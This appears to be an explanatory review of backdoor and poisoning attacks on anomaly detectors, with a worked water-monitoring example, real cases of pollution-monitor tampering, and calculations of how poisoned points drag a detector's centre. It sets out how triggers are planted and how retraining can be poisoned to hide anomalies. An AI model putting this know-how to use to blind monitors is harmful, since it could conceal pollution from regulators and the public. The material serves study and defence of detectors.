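# Backdoor attacks on anomaly-detection models

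## What an anomaly detector learns and what a backdoor changes

Anomaly detection means finding data that differ from what is normal for a system, such as signs of a fraudulent card payment, a failing pump or a network break-in. An anomaly detector is a model that gives each input a number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set limit, the threshold. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model during training and that appears only when an input carries a particular pattern or condition, the trigger. A backdoored anomaly detector still catches other anomalies but raises no alarm for those that carry the trigger.

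### Learning from normal data

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of every category it has to tell apart. Anomaly detectors seldom have such examples. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons: anomalies are rare, labelling takes expert time, and operators can't reasonably break a machine just to record the failure. Anomalies also vary without limit because anything that isn't normal counts as one, so even a good collection of past anomalies rarely represents future ones. The usual solution is to train on normal data alone and treat whatever departs from it as suspect.

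Normal data follow a probability distribution with density p(x), which is high where normal inputs are common and low where they are rare. An anomaly is an input x for which p(x) falls below a small cut-off. The detector estimates this low-density region, directly or indirectly, and assigns higher anomaly scores to inputs with lower density. The right score threshold depends on the application. A low threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. That may suit a hospital that must not miss a case, but it may exhaust control-room staff who watch thousands of readings an hour.

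Practitioners usually assume, rather than verify, that training data are normal. Ruff and colleagues point out that a machine may already have begun to degrade while engineers were recording its "normal" behaviour. The larger the share of such unnoticed anomalies, the more the range of behaviour that the detector treats as normal widens to include them. An attacker who adds or alters training examples deliberately exploits this same dependence on the training data.

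### Three ways to compute a score

Many detectors score an input by its reconstruction error, the difference between the input and a model's rebuilt copy of it. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Alves, Pinho and Gouveia (2026), in *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning*, found that recent work on multi-sensor data is converging on reconstruction models, often with the Transformer architecture. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), which looks for unusual ship movements, gives a typical rule in which the score is the squared reconstruction error and the threshold is the mean error on the training data plus five standard deviations. If the training errors averaged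 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.004, the detector would raise an alarm above 0.04. Tampered training samples with large errors would raise this threshold for every input.

Other detectors measure distance from a centre. A network maps each input to a point in its latent space (its space of internal representations), and training pulls the points for normal data towards a common centre. A new input's score is its distance from that centre, so the threshold is the radius of a sphere, and the detector classes any input outside the sphere as anomalous and the rest as normal. The best-known model of this kind is Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). Cheng and Yuan (2024), in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, attacked Deep SVDD and a close relative with sequences of computer log entries.

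A classifier can also be used as an anomaly detector. A classifier with ten classes assigns each picture ten probabilities that add up to 1. For an object from one of these classes, the highest probability is usually close to 1. For anything else, the probabilities tend to spread out, in the extreme case to 0.1 each. The anomaly score can then be one minus the highest probability. Such a detector has labels for several normal classes but usually no class for anomalies. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) attacked detectors of this type in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*.

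### Backdoors and triggers

Much of the later work on backdoors builds on *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes an attack on image classifiers. The researchers first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of its training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark, changed the label to a digit of their choice, and added the copies to the training set. In attacks with one target digit, the trained network labeled more than 99.9% of the marked images as that digit. Its error rate on unmarked images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data. The researchers then attacked a network that reads street signs, using a picture about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network read 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs,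 depending on the picture, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within three points of the clean network's 90%. It also misread a stop sign near the researchers' office as a speed-limit sign when they stuck a real yellow note on it.

The doctored images are poisoned samples, which are training examples that the attacker has added or altered. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, defines a backdoored model as one that gives the same answers as a clean model on clean data and the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. A trigger may replace the values of certain features, as the lit pixel does, or add something to them, such as a faint wave added to a series of traffic measurements.

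An attacker who backdoors an anomaly detector usually wants it to classify inputs with the trigger as normal. The detector gives each input x an anomaly score s(x) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold t. A backdoored detector still gives s(x) > t for most anomalies x, but if T(x) is the same anomaly with the trigger added, it gives s(T(x)) ≤ t and raises no alarm.

Cheng and Yuan set out three aims for the attacker. Triggered anomalies, meaning real anomalies that carry the trigger while the detector is in use, should pass as normal. Clean performance, meaning the detector's performance on inputs without the trigger, should stay high. The changes to the training data should be slight enough to escape both human observers and auditing software.

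Clean performance matters to the attacker because it gets the model accepted. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a user pays an outside company to train a network, tests it on held-out images, and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. Those images contain no trigger, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. Making the attack more reliable can also reduce clean performance. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of doctored digits in the training set, the attack became more reliable, but the error rate on ordinary digits rose. More poisoned samples also leave more for an auditor to find.

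### Poisoning and evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a model trained without tampering misjudges it, exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, argue that evasion is a burden in a running plant because the attacker has to compute new alterations in real time. Their timings only partly support this. One earlier evasion method needed 2.28 seconds per set of readings on average, but another needed 0.002 seconds after about 14 seconds of preparation. A backdoor does move the hard work to training, after which a fixed trigger can be enough, but the attacker has to reach the system twice, once to influence its training and once to put the trigger into its inputs.

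*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, uses "poisoning" for any manipulation of the training set meant to influence the model. This includes backdoors, which leave overall accuracy intact. Some poisoning makes the model worse, and ordinary testing can reveal that. If the damage is confined to one kind of input, such as stop signs, it affects only a small part of the test set and is easier to overlook. Walita and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for tampering that teaches a detector to accept one specific anomaly without a trigger. For this, the attacker must know in advance what readings the anomaly will produce.

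Walita and colleagues describe a backdoor in a face-recognition lock that lets in anyone wearing a certain pair of red glasses. With poisoning but no trigger, the lock might accept one particular intruder, with or without the glasses. In an evasion attack, nobody would have tampered with the lock, and the intruder would wear make-up designed to fool it.

### Why the usual recipe does not carry over

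The BadNets attack stamps a pattern on a training example and changes its label. Some anomaly detectors are also trained on labeled examples. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026), a study of attacks on detectors for connected devices and physical control systems, used about a million records of network traffic, each labeled as benign or as one of eight kinds of attack. An attacker could add a trigger to the attack records in such a dataset and label them benign, much as Gu and colleagues labeled stop signs as speed limits.

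A detector that trains only on normal data gives the attacker no such opportunity, since every example has the same implied label. Adding the trigger to normal training samples may achieve little, and the digit experiment suggests why. A marked seven labeled "three" contradicts all the unmarked sevens in the training set, so the network can fit both only by relying on the lit pixel. A normal sample with the trigger doesn't conflict with the other training data, so the detector can learn that such samples are normal without learning to classify anomalies with the trigger as normal.

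The attacker might instead label real anomalies as normal, which is dirty-label poisoning. Cheng and Yuan call this impractical because rule-based inspection could filter the anomalies out. That objection is strong where good rules exist but weaker elsewhere, since unnoticed anomalies easily get into training data by accident. The alternative is clean-label poisoning, in which every altered sample really is normal and correctly labeled. *BadSAD* (2024) applies this idea to image detectors and notes that unchanged labels make the tampering harder to spot. It also describes backdoors in such detectors as little studied.

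Often the attacker has no anomalies to work with. Taghavi and Mirzaei distorted normal images and used the results as stand-ins. It is harder when the trigger must hide a future anomaly and the attacker doesn't know what it will look like. Someone who plans to disturb an industrial process cannot easily predict, months earlier, which pressures and flows the sensors will report. Walita and colleagues had to solve this problem for a water network.

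### Measuring an attack

Suppose a clean detector with a threshold of 50 scores four anomalies 90, 80, 60 and 25, and five normal inputs 45, 30, 20, 15 and 10. Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector catches. It catches three of the four here, so its recall is 75%.

AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, and 0.5 is chance. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The anomaly scores higher in all but two of them, where the anomaly at 25 scores below the normal inputs at 30 and 45. The AUC is therefore 18/20 = 0.90.

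Now suppose that an attacker has backdoored the detector and adds the trigger to the same four anomalies. They score 70, 35, 18 and 12, while the normal inputs keep their scores. Three of the four score below the threshold, so the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered anomalies that the detector calls normal, is 75%. The AUC falls to 12 pairs out of 20, or 0.60. But the clean detector already missed one of the four anomalies without the trigger, which is a baseline of 25%, so the backdoor accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

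AUC can also make a detector look better than it is when anomalies are rare, as Alves and colleagues warn. If there are ten anomalies among 100,000 normal inputs and each anomaly scores higher than 99% of the normal inputs, the AUC is at least 0.99, but a threshold low enough to catch all ten may set off as many as 1,000 false alarms.

The BadNets recipe transfers poorly to anomaly detectors. On street scenes, Taghavi and Mirzaei backdoored a detector in the BadNets way and measured an AUC of 0.80 without triggers and 0.55 with them. They argue that ordinary backdoors shift the boundaries between known classes, whereas a detector depends on the boundary between the known and the unknown. The drop to near chance is still a serious loss, but their own attack brought the AUC down to 0.02, almost completely reversing the ranking. It did so partly by putting other triggers on normal images to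 make them look anomalous, so the figure does not measure only how well the attack conceals anomalies.

Cheng and Yuan's results show most clearly why a clean baseline is needed. They took normal sequences of 40 log entries from the Thunderbird supercomputer, replaced between one and six entries with abnormal ones, and ran the resulting sequences through two Deep SVDD detectors, one clean and one backdoored. The table gives their reported share of sequences that each detector classified as normal, and the difference between the two shares.

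| Abnormal entries | Clean detector | Backdoored detector | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.94% | 100.00% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 97.15% | 100.00% | 2.85 |
| 3 | 86.51% | 99.94% | 13.43 |
| 4 | 64.22% | 99.03% | 34.81 |
| 5 | 39.04% | 94.91% | 55.87 |
| 6 | 14.20% | 86.98% | 72.78 |

The backdoor adds almost nothing when a sequence has one abnormal entry, because the clean detector already misses nearly every such sequence. With six abnormal entries, the backdoor accounts for most of the attack's success. The success rate alone is therefore misleading, since it looks perfect with one abnormal entry and is lowest with six.

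Ordinary recall would not have revealed this, since the same clean detector caught 95.4% of the anomalies in the standard Thunderbird test set. The sequences in the attack test are a different kind of anomaly, mostly normal by construction, so a baseline is informative only if the clean detector receives the same inputs as the backdoored one. Clean detectors can also be weak on data other than logs. Across 14 attacks on a water network, the clean autoencoder of Walita and colleagues had an average recall of 0.58, and for one of the attacks it was 0.15, which left very little for a backdoor to hide.

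## A worked example: a water monitor that passes polluted samples

This example, which is small enough to work out by hand, shows how much the success of a backdoor attack depends on what the attacker can add to the training data. A station measures one contaminant in the water leaving a treatment plant. Each reading is a pair of numbers, the contaminant level in arbitrary units and a status flag that is 1 while the station is in a special state such as maintenance and 0 otherwise. The detector computes an anomaly score, the straight-line distance from the reading to the nearest training point, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5.

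### The clean detector

The training set holds three readings of normal water: (0.8, 0), (1.0, 0) and (1.2, 0). Polluted water at (3.0, 0) lies 1.8 from the nearest of them, so it raises the alarm. Without the flag, every level from 0.3 to 1.7 passes. Water at 0.1 would also raise the alarm, although it is cleaner than usual, because the score measures how unfamiliar a reading is, not how harmful the water is.

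The attacker wants polluted water to pass whenever the flag is 1, so the flag is the trigger. In the clean detector, a flagged reading always raises the alarm, even if the water is clean, because no training reading carries the flag and every flagged reading is therefore at least 1.0 from the nearest training reading. The polluted reading (3.0, 1) scores √(1.8² + 1²), or about 2.06, compared with 1.8 for the same water without the flag.

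### Adding clean water with the flag

Suppose first that the attacker can add only readings that really are normal, which is called clean-label poisoning, and chooses (0.8, 1), (1.0, 1) and (1.2, 1). Clean water with the flag now passes, but the detector still catches the triggered anomaly (3.0, 1), which is 1.8 from its nearest neighbour, (1.2, 1). The added readings remove the flag's contribution to the score but leave the contaminant's unchanged. Adding more copies of them would not reduce the distance.

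Teaching a detector that the trigger is normal is not the same as teaching it to ignore the pollutant.

### Adding polluted water with the flag

Now suppose the attacker can label polluted samples as normal and adds (2.5, 1), (3.0, 1) and (3.5, 1) to the original three readings. This is dirty-label poisoning. The triggered anomaly (3.0, 1) matches a training point exactly, so it scores 0 and passes. Without the flag, the same water is 1.0 away from that point, and the detector still catches it.

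| Reading | Clean detector | Clean-label poisoning | Dirty-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water, no flag (1.0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polluted water, no flag (3.0, 0) | 1.8, alarm | 1.8, alarm | 1.0, alarm |
| Clean water, flag (1.0, 1) | 1.0, alarm | 0 | 1.0, alarm |
| Polluted water, flag (3.0, 1) | 2.06, alarm | 1.8, alarm | 0 |

The backdoored detector raises exactly the same alarms as the clean one on unflagged water, so alarms won't reveal the backdoor in a test without the flag, however many readings it includes. A flagged point and an unflagged one are always at least 1.0 apart, twice the threshold, so the poisoned samples can never bring an unflagged reading's score below the threshold. The scores do change, from 1.8 to 1.0 for the polluted reading in the table. An auditor might notice this by comparing them with scores kept from an earlier, clean version, but not by counting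 alarms.

This secrecy depends on how the engineers encoded the flag. If they had used 0 and 0.3 instead of 0 and 1, polluted water without the flag would lie only 0.3 from a poisoned sample and would also pass, so an ordinary test would expose the tampering.

The attacker also has to guess roughly how polluted the water will be. The three poisoned samples let flagged water pass at levels from 2.0 to 4.0, but at 5.0 it scores 1.5 and raises the alarm. A single poisoned sample at (3.0, 1) would cover levels from 2.5 to 3.5. One sample is enough only because the score uses a single neighbour. If the detector averaged the distances to the three nearest training points, one poisoned sample would leave (3.0, 1) with a score of 1.43, while all three would lower it to 0.33.

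Clean-label poisoning works better against some real detectors than against the one in this example. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) added trigger packets only to the benign network traffic of a single device in the training data. The model then classified malicious traffic containing those packets as benign, but still classified traffic without them correctly. A plausible explanation is that a neural network, unlike a detector that measures distance to stored readings, can give one feature enough weight to override the others. Clean-label poisoning can therefore succeed, but only if training leads the detector to give the trigger more weight than the signs of an anomaly.

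### How realistic the example is

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a backdoored detector of air or water pollution, so the polluted-water example is hypothetical. Several parts of it do exist, including the detectors.

*Research on Abnormal Data Identification and Early Warning Model* (Yu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an anomaly-detection model built at the environmental monitoring centre of Zhejiang Province in China. Three experts labeled 54,857 normal and 8,503 abnormal records for the model, which classified 96.8% of records correctly. After staff deal with an alarm, they report the outcome to the system, which adjusts its thresholds and parameters. Someone able to falsify those reports could influence the model long after its first training.

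In *Time-EAPCR*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on the Luoshi River in Yunnan, where nine sensors took readings every four hours for two years. They labelled a record an anomaly if the water was worse than the lowest class in the national quality standard, which made 483 of the 4,130 records anomalies. This rule makes the dirty-label attack harder, because anyone with the raw readings can recompute the labels and find a polluted sample labelled normal.

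An even simpler obstacle is a separate rule that raises an alarm at any level above 2.0, which in the toy example would catch (3.0, 1) whatever the training set contained. A learned detector is useful when every reading is within its limit but the combination of readings, or their pattern over time, is unusual. A realistic backdoor would have to hide that kind of anomaly, so the use of a single contaminant level is the least realistic part of the example.

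The status flag closely resembles the marks required under *关于发布《污染物排放自动监测设备标记规则》的公告* (2022), a notice from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment on data from automatic emission monitors. Plants must mark the periods when their monitors are faulty or under maintenance, or when production or treatment equipment is starting, stopping or broken. They set these marks themselves and normally have until noon to mark the previous day's data by hand. A late mark could not act as a trigger in a detector that scores each reading as it arrives, but it could in one that reviews the record afterwards.

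Chinese law already treats a false status mark as fraud. *生态环境监测条例* (2025), the State Council's regulation on environmental monitoring, has been in force since January 2026. It prohibits false status marks, unauthorised changes to a monitor's parameters and the use of cheating tools. Plants face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. A monitoring contractor can be fined up to 2 million yuan in serious cases and banned from the business.

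### The nearest backdoor experiment

The closest published work concerns the operation of a water plant rather than water quality. Kim, Kim and Euom (2025), in *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. Readings from two of its flow meters normally rise and fall together. The researchers altered about 100,000 of 449,919 records so that these readings moved in opposite directions, adjusted a tank level to keep the data physically plausible, and retrained a detector on 80% of the altered records. They report an attack success rate of 68.5%. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.964 to 0.893.

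The result supports the toy attack less than it might seem to, because the mismatch between the meters is both the trigger and the anomaly. The experiment therefore does not show a harmless-looking signal hiding some other fault. Kim and colleagues call their poisoning clean-label, but they also treat broken relationships of this kind as a sign of malfunction or attack, so the poisoning is closer to labelling polluted water as normal. They give no success rate for the clean detector on the same records, so it is unclear how much of the 68.5% is due to the backdoor. A careful buyer might also notice the lower F1 score.

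Walita and colleagues' experiment on a water-distribution network, too, dealt with the plant's operation and not with pollutants.

### Deceiving the sensor

Most real attacks on environmental monitoring have changed what the instrument measures and left the software alone. In *HeatPulse* (2024), Morand, Boubrima and colleagues showed that heat can do this from a distance. A low-cost nitrogen dioxide sensor produces a voltage that depends on both the gas and the temperature, so the device measures the temperature with a second probe and subtracts the temperature's effect. The researchers heated only the gas probe with a laser, so the second probe still registered room temperature and the correction failed.

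Indoors, with the laser 30 cm away, the reading rose by about 15 parts per billion (ppb) within a minute. It then settled about 1 ppb below the true value, and dropped to about 15 ppb below when the laser was switched off. Outdoors, where the true level averaged 15 ppb, the reading swung up by 11 ppb and down by 9 ppb. The drop after the laser is switched off is brief, so an attacker who wanted to suppress an alarm would have to time it to the pollution peak.

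The experiment involved no learned model, but it showed that someone without access to the sensor's software can still put a distinctive shape into its readings, here a sharp rise followed by a sharp fall. In principle, such a shape could serve as a backdoor trigger, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Tampering with official monitors

Cruder methods have worked on official equipment. In 2016 a group in Xi'an, China, stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers of a state air-quality station. According to the case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, one of them had kept a key and memorised the password while the station was moving, and others deleted surveillance footage. On the evening of 5 March the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41% in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The national monitoring centre noticed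 the low figures in an audit that day, and a court later sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

An equally simple trick can fool wastewater monitors. Inspectors at a food company in Fujian found that someone had cut the sampling line and put the end leading to the analyser into a mineral-water bottle. According to the official case report, *福建馥华食品有限公司伪造自动监测数据案* (2016), they became suspicious because the ammonia readings would jump, stay almost flat for a while, and jump again. The Fushun Ecology and Environment Bureau, in *环境违法行为典型案例*, describes a 2024 case in which an employee of the maintenance contractor put a nitrogen monitor's tube into a plastic bottle.

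One method resembles a trigger more closely because it adds something to the polluted water. Sixth Tone, in *Wastewater Treatment Company Suspected of ‘Polluting Environment’*, reports that a firm in Huzhou allegedly dosed its effluent with a chemical that masked the result of a standard test for organic pollution without treating the pollutants. Unlike a backdoor, this method exploited the chemistry of the test and required no prior tampering with the monitor. According to the same report, Chinese authorities recorded 270 cases of data manipulation in their automatic monitoring system in ten months.

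Tampering sometimes targets the monitoring software. In Sichuan in 2021, inspectors found 3,292.9 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre in a chemical company's exhaust gas, well above the legal limit. Enviliance, in *China’s MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data*, reports that someone had altered the software so that it did not pass on the true values. Odd data had prompted this inspection too.

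Regulators caught several of these schemes because the falsified readings looked unnatural, either too steady or inconsistent with those from neighbouring stations. An anomaly detector could automate that check. A polluter who already falsifies readings might therefore benefit most from a backdoor that hides signs of the falsification rather than the pollution.

### The Volkswagen comparison

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with a defeat device, software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. This is the best-known case of cheating on a pollution test, and it involved no machine learning. The software used the steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognize a test. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times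 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Like a backdoored detector, Volkswagen's cars behaved well during tests and differently under other conditions. But the company's engineers wrote the rule for this by hand, so an investigator with the code could in principle find and read it. The attacker in the toy example writes no rule and only adds three lines to a table of readings. In a neural network, the resulting behaviour would be spread across the trained weights.

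Volkswagen's defeat device had to detect an emissions test in order to lower emissions during it. A backdoored model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, so it can pass a test without detecting it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where they were always high. The same approach would reveal a backdoor only if the trigger happened to occur during the measurements.

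Tampering is simpler when the people who run the test do it. *Courts tighten grip on vehicle emissions cheats* (Cao, 2025) describes an inspection company in Hunan that used a simulator and cheating software to falsify the reports of more than 400 vehicles.

### Who would gain, and what access they would need

A plant that discharges more than its permit allows has the most obvious motive, since it saves on treatment and avoids fines. The South China Morning Post reported, in *Beijing detains waste firm workers in fake air pollution data case*, that supervisors at a Beijing waste company allegedly told staff to manipulate data once they realised that sulphur dioxide emissions had exceeded the standard. Under the Chinese rules, such a plant operates its own monitor and sets its own status marks, so it controls the trigger. It also supplies some of the data a regulator might use to train a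 detector, but it would not normally control the training, and its records would be mixed with those of many other plants.

A maintenance contractor has similar access, possibly at many sites. The company that trains the detector could plant a backdoor most easily, but it would still need someone at the plant to set the flag. Officials can also have a motive. In the Xi'an case, one defendant knew of the tampering and asked only for a lower pollution index. The station's data fed into a national ranking of 74 cities.

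An outsider who wanted to contaminate a water supply would face the hardest task, because they would need to reach both the training data and the live inputs. A survey of real incidents in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that manual intervention had so far prevented contamination.

For most of these people, a bottle of clean water is cheaper than a backdoor, and it also falsifies the record. With the backdoor in the toy example, the detector raises no alarm, but the plant's data still show a contaminant level of 3.0 to anyone who looks. However, an inspector who visits the plant finds nothing wrong with the equipment, and because the readings are genuine, they have none of the unnatural patterns that exposed the other schemes. A backdoor would be worthwhile only where people rely on the alarm and seldom read the data behind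 it, or where independent sampling is rare.

Regulators are moving towards that kind of reliance. Caixin, in *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026), reports that on-site checks in China fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the rate at which inspectors found problems rose, which officials attribute to satellites, AI and data analysis. This helps enforcement if the screening is sound, but inspectors are now less likely to visit a site that the software never flags. Language models are not yet reliable enough to double-check the records. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench*, tested them on 2,521 questions of 14 kinds from real enforcement cases, and found them good at applying explicit rules but unreliable at spotting contradictions in the evidence.

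## How tampered data reach the training set

How hard it is to tamper with training data depends on who keeps the data, who trains the detector, and whether training ever ends. An attacker can use five main routes, some of which leave the victim's own records unaltered.

### Insiders and suppliers who edit records

An employee, a maintenance contractor or a data supplier with write access to the stored data can add records or alter existing ones before anyone trains the detector. They do not need access to the model or the training software. Walita and colleagues give the attack on Maroochy Water Services in Australia as an example of an insider threat. That attack targeted a control system, so it is evidence of hostile insiders at water utilities but not of insiders poisoning training data.

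Added records make the dataset larger than it should be for the period it covers. Altered records leave its size unchanged but no longer match copies kept elsewhere, such as a backup or the sensor's own log. Signing records makes later edits easier to spot. None of these checks helps if the value was already false when it was recorded, as happened when someone put a monitor's sampling tube into a bottle of clean water.

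### Outside trainers

A detector for an industrial process has to fit one particular plant, so the operator usually gives the plant's data to a vendor, who trains the model. A dishonest vendor, or an attacker who has broken into a vendor's systems, controls the data, the training objective and the finished weights. Some attacks change the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises.

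The operator's own copy of the data remains clean, so inspecting it doesn't reveal the tampering. Ordinary tests of the finished model also miss it, as in Gu and colleagues' scenario. The operator could have a second company train a detector on the same data, then compare the two detectors' scores. But scores also differ somewhat between detectors trained without tampering, and the comparison can expose a backdoor only if some inputs contain the trigger.

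### Public datasets

Someone who publishes a dataset, contributes to it or hosts a copy can pass tampered records to everyone who trains on it. This attacker controls the records but usually does not know who the victims are or what models they use, and must later get the trigger into a victim's inputs. Users can compare a file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the publisher's. This check reveals copies altered after publication, but not tampering that took place before it.

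Plant operators have little reason to train on public data, since one plant's normal readings may be abnormal at another. Network intrusion detectors are more exposed to tampering through public data. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, for example, uses CIC-IDS-2018, a public traffic dataset from an installation with 420 machines and 30 servers.

### Pretrained feature extractors

Many developers of image detectors download an encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers called features. They train only a small model of their own on those features. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by the supplier of such an encoder. The supplier trains it to give ordinary pictures almost the same features as a clean encoder would, but to give pictures with the trigger the features of a chosen target class. A detector built on this encoder can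 inherit the backdoor even if the developer's own training data are clean.

Wang and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind that used a visible patch succeeded 99% of the time, while two with subtler triggers succeeded about 62% and 85% of the time. They note that their own attack works only if the customer takes an encoder from an untrusted source.

These attacks targeted classifiers, and Wang and colleagues did not test theirs on an anomaly detector. A detector that measures distance between features seems just as vulnerable. If the encoder produces the features of an intact part when shown a cracked part with the trigger, the anomaly score will be low no matter how carefully the customer chose the training pictures. But the attacker doesn't know what the customer will build, so they have to guess what will count as normal.

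### Retraining on data gathered in operation

A system's normal behavior changes as equipment ages and people use it differently. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which data from a single testbed changed so much between two recording periods that a detector trained on the older data became useless. Operators therefore retrain detectors on recent data, so attackers who can't alter the stored records may still be able to tamper with the training data by influencing what the system records next.

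An anomaly detector that retrains on incoming data usually learns only from data that raised no alarm. Each poisoned sample must therefore pass as normal when it arrives, so the attacker has to shift the data gradually. The victim could notice this slow drift or, if the attacker shifts the data too far, false alarms on normal inputs.

Of the four retraining attacks below, only the one in *Continual Backdoor Training* uses a trigger. The other three (the centre-drift, faked-sensor and sound attacks) train the detector to accept a particular anomaly, so they are poisoning attacks but not backdoors.

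### How far accepted points can drag the centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a detector simple enough for exact calculation. Its centre c is the mean of its training points, and it raises an alarm for any input farther than a fixed radius r from c. It adds every accepted input to its training data and discards the rest. The attacker can add points but cannot change old ones, and wants the detector to accept a target at a distance d > r from the original centre.

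The detector rejects any poisoned point that lies farther from the current centre than the sphere's radius, r. An accepted point moves the centre most towards the target when it lies on the edge of the sphere, on the straight line from the centre to the target. Anywhere else, it would move the centre less or partly sideways.

Suppose first that the detector keeps a fixed window of n points. In the simplest version, it makes room for a new point x by discarding one point's worth of weight at the current centre. The new centre is then

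c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

The distance from c to x is at most r, so each point shifts the centre by at most r/n. The detector accepts the target once the centre is within r of it, so the centre must move d − r, which takes n(d − r)/r points. With a window of 1,000 points and a target three radii away, the attacker needs 2,000 points. A busy network might deliver those in seconds, but a river station that takes a reading every four hours would take 11 months.

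If the detector discards its oldest point instead, the centre can move more than r/n per step, because the shift is (x − x_old)/n and the oldest point may lie far behind the centre. Once the attacker's points fill the window, the centre trails the newest point by about n/2 steps. That gap equals r, so the centre moves about 2r/n per step. The attack then takes roughly half as many points, but the number still rises in proportion to the distance.

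Now suppose that the detector never discards anything. After i poisoned points the dataset contains n + i points, so the latest one shifted the centre by at most r/(n + i). The shifts from k points add up to

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ r ln(1 + k/n).

Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes about n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially with D. The table compares this with the simplest fixed window, for a detector that starts with 1,000 points.

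| Shift of the centre | Points needed, fixed window | Points needed, growing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |
| 10 radii | 10,000 | about 22 million |

Kloft and Laskov also conclude that the attacker's effort grows linearly when the detector uses a fixed window and exponentially when it has unlimited memory. They credit the exponential result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. But the unlimited memory that helps a detector resist the attacker's points also makes it slow to adapt to genuine changes, which are the reason for retraining.

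The table applies when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the rest is normal, the normal points keep pulling the centre back. With the simplest window, when the centre is D radii from its starting point, a poisoned point pushes it away by r/n and a normal point pulls it back by Dr/n on average. These effects balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore hold the centre only 0.11 radii from its starting point, however long the attack lasts. Shifting it by one radius requires half of the data, and shifting it by two radii requires two-thirds. Kloft and Laskov also find a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain when the attacker's share is restricted, and their tests on real web traffic confirmed that their limits were tight.

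This balance assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal inputs. Once the centre has moved by more than one radius, its original position lies outside the sphere, so even an average normal input raises an alarm. The rejected inputs no longer pull the centre back, which helps the attacker, but operators would almost certainly notice alarms on ordinary data. A sphere of radius r cannot contain both the original centre and a target more than 2r away, so hiding a distant anomaly from this detector means raising alarms on normal inputs. Kloft and Laskov treat a cap on false alarms as a second safeguard. They also keep the radius fixed, since an attacker could poison a radius that adapted to the data.

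### Faking the signal of one sensor

The region that a neural network accepts as normal need not be a sphere, so the network may learn to accept a distant anomaly and still accept normal data. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tried to make autoencoders that monitor industrial plants do this. Their attacker controls one or more sensors and sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. For example, the attacker might report a low water level in a full tank so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. A detector that had not been poisoned would raise an alarm at the false reading.

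The simpler of two poisoning methods starts from a normal signal and moves it halfway towards the planned false one. If the result raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on the result and the attacker takes the next step from there. This repeats until the detector accepts the planned signal. The other method works backwards through the training process to calculate which change to the poisoned signal would most reduce the detector's error on the planned one. Both methods require full knowledge of the detector.

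The 2022 study, an extended version of this work, includes results for seven attacks that each falsify a tank level in SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. When the detector processed two consecutive readings at a time, the simpler method hid all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 poisoned samples each. When it processed 30 at a time, the method hid six of them, using 5 to 39 samples each. Each detector covered only three or four of the testbed's 51 signals, which probably made the attacker's task easier. A single sample is a long stretch of signal, and in many tests on artificial signals, the poison was several times larger than the original training set. An operator might well notice a disturbance that lasts so long.

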